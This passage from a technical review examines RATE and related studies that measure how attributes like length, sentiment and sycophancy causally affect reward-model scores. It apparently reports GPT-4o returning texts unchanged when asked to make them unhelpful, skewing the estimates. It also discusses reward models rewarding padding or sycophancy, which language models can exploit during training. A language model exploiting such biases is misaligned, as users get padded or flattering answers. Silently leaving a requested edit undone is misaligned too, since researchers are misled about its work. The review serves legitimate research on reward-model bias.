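Reber and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their October 2024 preprint. It can affect even attributes that seem unrelated to the prompt. In one HelpSteer example, the user asks whether the author of a passage has a biased tone, and the original response begins "No, the author does not". When asked to make the response more complex, GPT-4o wrote "Certainly, the author refrains from", which sounds like a yes until the rest of the sentence contradicts it.

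Showing GPT-4o the prompt would probably prevent some of these mistakes. It might also lead the model to write a new answer instead of editing the old one, so researchers would have to compare rewrites made with and without the prompt on a sample.

The preprint also acknowledges that models with safety training resist making a text unhelpful. A retelling of the story of Jesus and the woman at the well may be an example. All three versions have a reward of 0.15391, so GPT-4o seems to have returned the text unchanged both times. RATE records this as a response on which helpfulness has no effect. Enough such refusals would make a reward model appear insensitive to helpfulness only because the rewriter had left the texts unchanged.

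### Checking the quality of rewrites

Reber and colleagues inspect samples, reword their instructions, and avoid data on which the attribute is ill-defined. They concede that judging the rewrites is ultimately subjective, but in their experience it is not too difficult. They leave more formal validation to future work.

Anyone who reads the rewrites should notice the chat replies and the song list without songs. But they are still in the published appendix, so inspection did not lead the researchers to remove every failure. Leaving out awkward data is reasonable for an attribute like sentiment, as long as nobody applies the estimate to the kinds of text left out. Researchers could also report how often each flip failed in each direction, which would take only a few lines of code for opening vowels.

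Later work treats imperfect rewrites as normal. *VoirDire* (2026), which describes a way to combine the verdicts of several automated judges, uses rewrites to change properties that should not affect those verdicts. Its mathematical model allows for rewrites that pass the checks but still accidentally change the quality being judged or make other unintended changes. The checks need only keep both kinds of error small compared with the intended change. GPT-4o's sentiment edits to film reviews may well meet that standard, but judging by the printed samples, its helpfulness edits often do not.

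He et al. try to prevent bad edits. A language model first reads a high-scoring and a low-scoring response and quotes the passages that show a given behaviour. If the behaviour is ambiguous, or both responses share it, the researchers drop that comparison. Otherwise they give the rewriter the quoted passages to show it where to edit, and instruct it to preserve everything else, including errors. Each edit starts from an original response, so the rewriter never has to restore content that an earlier rewrite deleted. However, there is no second rewrite to cancel the rewriter's accidental changes.

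## Results on public reward models and in later studies

Reber and colleagues also compared RATE with the naive estimator on ordinary data, using texts from IMDB, ELI5 and HelpSteer. They chose three reward models that did well on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2: ArmoRM, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (FsfairX) and OffsetBias. The company NCSOFT designed OffsetBias to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for long responses.

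The naive estimates are much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. The paper plots the estimates as bars in units of standard deviations, which makes reward models with different scales comparable.

### Why the two estimates differ

The naive estimates are probably larger partly because of confounding, since responses that human raters call helpful or complex tend to be better in other ways too. The rewrites also contribute to the gap. GPT-4o often failed to restore the content it had deleted to make a response unhelpful, so RATE's estimate for helpfulness is probably too low.

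When told to make a response more complex, GPT-4o mostly chose fancier words. For example, it changed "made a gift" to "bestowed a philanthropic gift". HelpSteer's raters may instead have called a response complex because it covered more difficult material. If so, the two estimators measure different kinds of complexity and could disagree even without confounding.

For sentiment, RATE's larger estimate could mean that the naive comparison understated the effect, or that GPT-4o exaggerates sentiment in its rewrites. The appendix prints eight randomly chosen IMDB examples with ArmoRM's rewards. Their average RATE difference is 0.0075, about twice the single-rewrite average of 0.0038. In seven of the eight, the second rewrite overshot the original's reward, scoring higher if the review was positive and lower if it was negative. Exaggeration would produce this pattern, though eight reviews are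 too few to measure the size of the overshoot.

The comparison between the naive and RATE estimates matters most for OffsetBias. By the naive estimates, NCSOFT greatly reduced FsfairX's preference for length. RATE estimates a smaller length effect for FsfairX, so there was less to remove. The October 2024 preprint reported that OffsetBias had removed the remaining length bias but had incidentally penalised complexity. The final version describes the improvement as smaller than it appears and says only that OffsetBias may penalise complexity. Given how GPT-4o makes text complex, OffsetBias could simply be penalising inflated wording, as many readers would want.

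### Is length bias an artefact?

Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias often reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The appendix also has eight random ELI5 examples for length, which allow a rough check. These are ArmoRM's average rewards:

| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single-rewrite difference | RATE difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
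| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 | +0.029 | +0.004 |
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 | +0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | | | | +0.019 | +0.002 |

Most of the single-rewrite effect disappears under RATE, as it should if GPT-4o's polish raised the rewards and length did not. The short answers seem to fit this explanation, since they gained 0.029 in reward when GPT-4o expanded them and kept most of the gain when it shortened them again.

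The long answers don't fit as well, because they lost reward when GPT-4o shortened them and recovered none of it when GPT-4o made them longer again. Shortening probably removed facts or explanations that the second rewrite could not restore. If so, RATE is comparing a short answer with a padded version of itself.

Content may also explain part of the short answers' gain. One answer lists the advantages of solid-state drives, and its first point is only "Smaller form factors available". GPT-4o expanded each point, and when it shortened the text again, it kept an explanation that these drives "come in smaller sizes than HDDs". The reward was 0.134 for the original, 0.174 for the expanded version and 0.163 for the final one. The final text is more informative than the original, so some of the gain that RATE cancels may have been a reward for the added information.

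RATE's small estimate is therefore better evidence that ArmoRM doesn't reward padding than that informative length has no effect on its scores. Padding may well be the right thing to measure for studying bias, since a reward model should give a higher score to an answer with more useful content. But the naive estimate includes the reward for that content, so not all of the gap between the two estimates is error.

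He and colleagues print one example that, unlike these eight, is evidence about FsfairX. FsfairX gave a concise answer about mixing red and blue paint a reward of −0.66, and adding conversational padding and examples lowered the reward by 3.3 points. This single, selected example shows only that FsfairX doesn't always reward extra words.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) separates padding from content. For some pairs, the researchers change the length but preserve the meaning, with edits such as inserting filler or removing repetition. For others, they keep the length roughly constant and change the content, with edits such as removing details. An automatic classifier checks whether the meaning is preserved. They count a preference as length-biased if more than half of the length-only edits reverse it. A longer response that wins because its content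 is better does not count as biased. This defines a change in length more cleanly than the instruction "make it longer" does, provided the classifier detects lost details.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that length bias is real in some reward models. The researchers tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, on grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a language model produced a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a more verbose version of the correct one (477 words). The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored the concise correct solution above the incorrect one, and repeated the comparison with the verbose correct solution. An unbiased reward model should do equally well in both comparisons.

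All five showed a statistically significant difference, but the direction varied. The oldest, built on the language model DeBERTa, performed at chance with concise solutions and much better with verbose ones. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

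Naive confounding can't explain these results, because the researchers compare two versions of the same correct solution. Other side effects of rewriting could still contribute, since only the verbose version was rewritten. The same paper finds that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. Shortening the verbose solutions again and scoring the results would have shown how much of the difference came from rewriting.

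If a reward model scores long answers higher on some prompts and short answers higher on others, the average effect of length can be near zero even though length often decides which response wins. A small effect in ArmoRM also does not guarantee a small effect in other reward models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias, including length, and found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, was still highly susceptible to several.

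### Preference rates from double rewrites

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's two rewrites to study five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They collected 100 queries for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, the queries were real questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy queries express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

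GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to amplify the feature, and then rewrote that text to remove the feature. Unlike Reber and colleagues, the researchers showed GPT-4o the query when it rewrote the answer. Four reward models scored the two rewritten texts. Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged which text was better, and three people voted on each pair.

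The reward models preferred the verbose version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%, so the models favoured length more than people do. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but this matched the human rate, so it is much weaker evidence of a fault. Over all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

A preference rate ignores how large each difference in reward is, so it differs from the average effect that RATE estimates. Suppose the verbose response wins by 0.1 points in 60 pairs out of 100 and loses by 0.5 points in the other 40. The preference rate is 60%, but the average effect of verbosity is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.14 points. So a 60.1% preference for verbose responses could occur with an average effect that is zero or even negative. With 100 queries, a rate near 60% also has a margin of error of about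 10 percentage points for a single reward model. Averaging over four models reduces this error less than it would if their errors were independent, because all four learned from the same preference data and scored the same pairs.

Each pair also starts from an ordinary GPT-4o answer, so the pairs test only one direction of change. The results therefore correspond to the ATU, and there is no estimate corresponding to the ATT that could offset any drift between the two rewrites.

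Some of the second instructions do more than reverse the first change. To undo vagueness, the researchers told GPT-4o to go into more depth on one aspect while keeping the length about the same. That adds new information, so the pair consists of a broad answer and a detailed one. For structure, the second instruction printed in the appendix tells GPT-4o to remove agreeable language and doesn't mention structure. This is probably a copying error, since a preference rate of 89.5% would be surprising if both versions were equally structured. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code first.

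Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to reduce the biases. They had GPT-4o add a feature to responses that people had already rejected, and trained the reward models to keep scoring these below the chosen responses. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two features that the reward models had not favoured more than people did. Before developers train away a preference for some feature, they need to know whether people share it.

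### Attributes that nobody chose in advance

He and colleagues object that attributes chosen in advance can be too coarse and can't reveal preferences outside the list, and that explaining each new example requires new rewrites. The first objection is a good one, because nobody would have thought to list "mentions goblins" as an attribute. The second applies more to methods that explain individual preferences, such as Jiang and colleagues' method. RATE estimates an average, so researchers need to generate the rewrites only once per attribute and dataset.

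RewardExplainer, the alternative that He and colleagues propose, is a language model that reads a high-scoring and a low-scoring response and suggests specific behaviours that might explain the difference, such as "Uses concise, direct wording instead of conversational filler." A second language model adds the behaviour to the low-scoring response and removes it from the high-scoring one. The suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. The researchers use these results to train RewardExplainer to make suggestions that are more likely to pass.

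For FsfairX, 48.4% of the best version's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's and 21.1% of those from Jiang and colleagues' method. With the best version, He and colleagues also found superficial behaviours that reward models favour, and trained the models against these behaviours. FsfairX's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such behaviours, rose from 70.2 to 77.8. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it only to 74.8.

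Their evaluation of rewriting methods is directly relevant to RATE. GPT-5-mini rewrote 50 pairs of responses, and a judge rated each rewrite from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and preserving everything else. With a plain instruction, rewrites that added a behaviour averaged 9.38, and those that removed one averaged 7.97. GPT-5-mini was also the judge, but the gap was similar with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, with averages of 9.44 and 8.43.

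RATE uses the same kind of plain instruction. If removal also works less well with GPT-4o, the assumption that errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite is doubtful. The ratings can't show how far off the estimates would be, because they combine incomplete removal with unintended changes.

When He and colleagues also showed the rewriter which passages to edit, the averages rose to 9.60 and 9.32 and the gap nearly closed. Their procedure also discards ambiguous behaviours, so the quoted passages may not account for all of the improvement. RATE could likewise quote the relevant passages from the original response for its first rewrite, but the second rewrite would need passages from the first.

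Other studies use a single rewrite. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives the rewriter a detailed analysis of what to change and tells it to change nothing else. *VoirDire* reuses GPT-4 rewrites in its tests, some adding emojis and formatting to answers and others adding references. It notes that these rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer. A second rewrite could help cancel this side effect.

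### From reward to behaviour

Reber and colleagues point out that even a perfect estimate of an attribute's effect on reward is not enough to predict how a language model trained on that reward will behave. Suppose a reward model rewards only accuracy, and longer responses to the same prompt are more often accurate. Length then has no causal effect on reward, but best-of-N sampling will still select longer responses on average. A developer who wants to predict the length of the selected responses would do better with a naive comparison of responses to the same prompt than with RATE.

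During reinforcement learning, a language model can change many attributes at once, and it tends towards whichever changes raise the reward most easily. An attribute with a large effect on the reward may hardly change if the model rarely produces it. A small effect may also add up to a large one if the model can keep adding more of the attribute. RATE measures the effect of one ordinary edit, such as making an answer somewhat longer, and that effect may not continue when training makes responses much longer than those in the dataset.

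Corrections to a reward model face the same difficulty. Fein and colleagues warn that a length correction based on an average over all prompts may not work for best-of-N sampling, which selects among responses to a single prompt. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their corrected reward models on RewardBench, which they acknowledge is only a coarse measure of practical usefulness.

Kim and colleagues also trained a language model with their corrected reward model. The language model's responses became more concise, so in this case the change in the reward did affect behaviour. Researchers could help settle the dispute about OffsetBias with a similar experiment, training the same language model once with FsfairX and once with OffsetBias and comparing the lengths of its responses. If the lengths differed little, NCSOFT's correction would have mattered less in practice than the naive estimates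 suggest.
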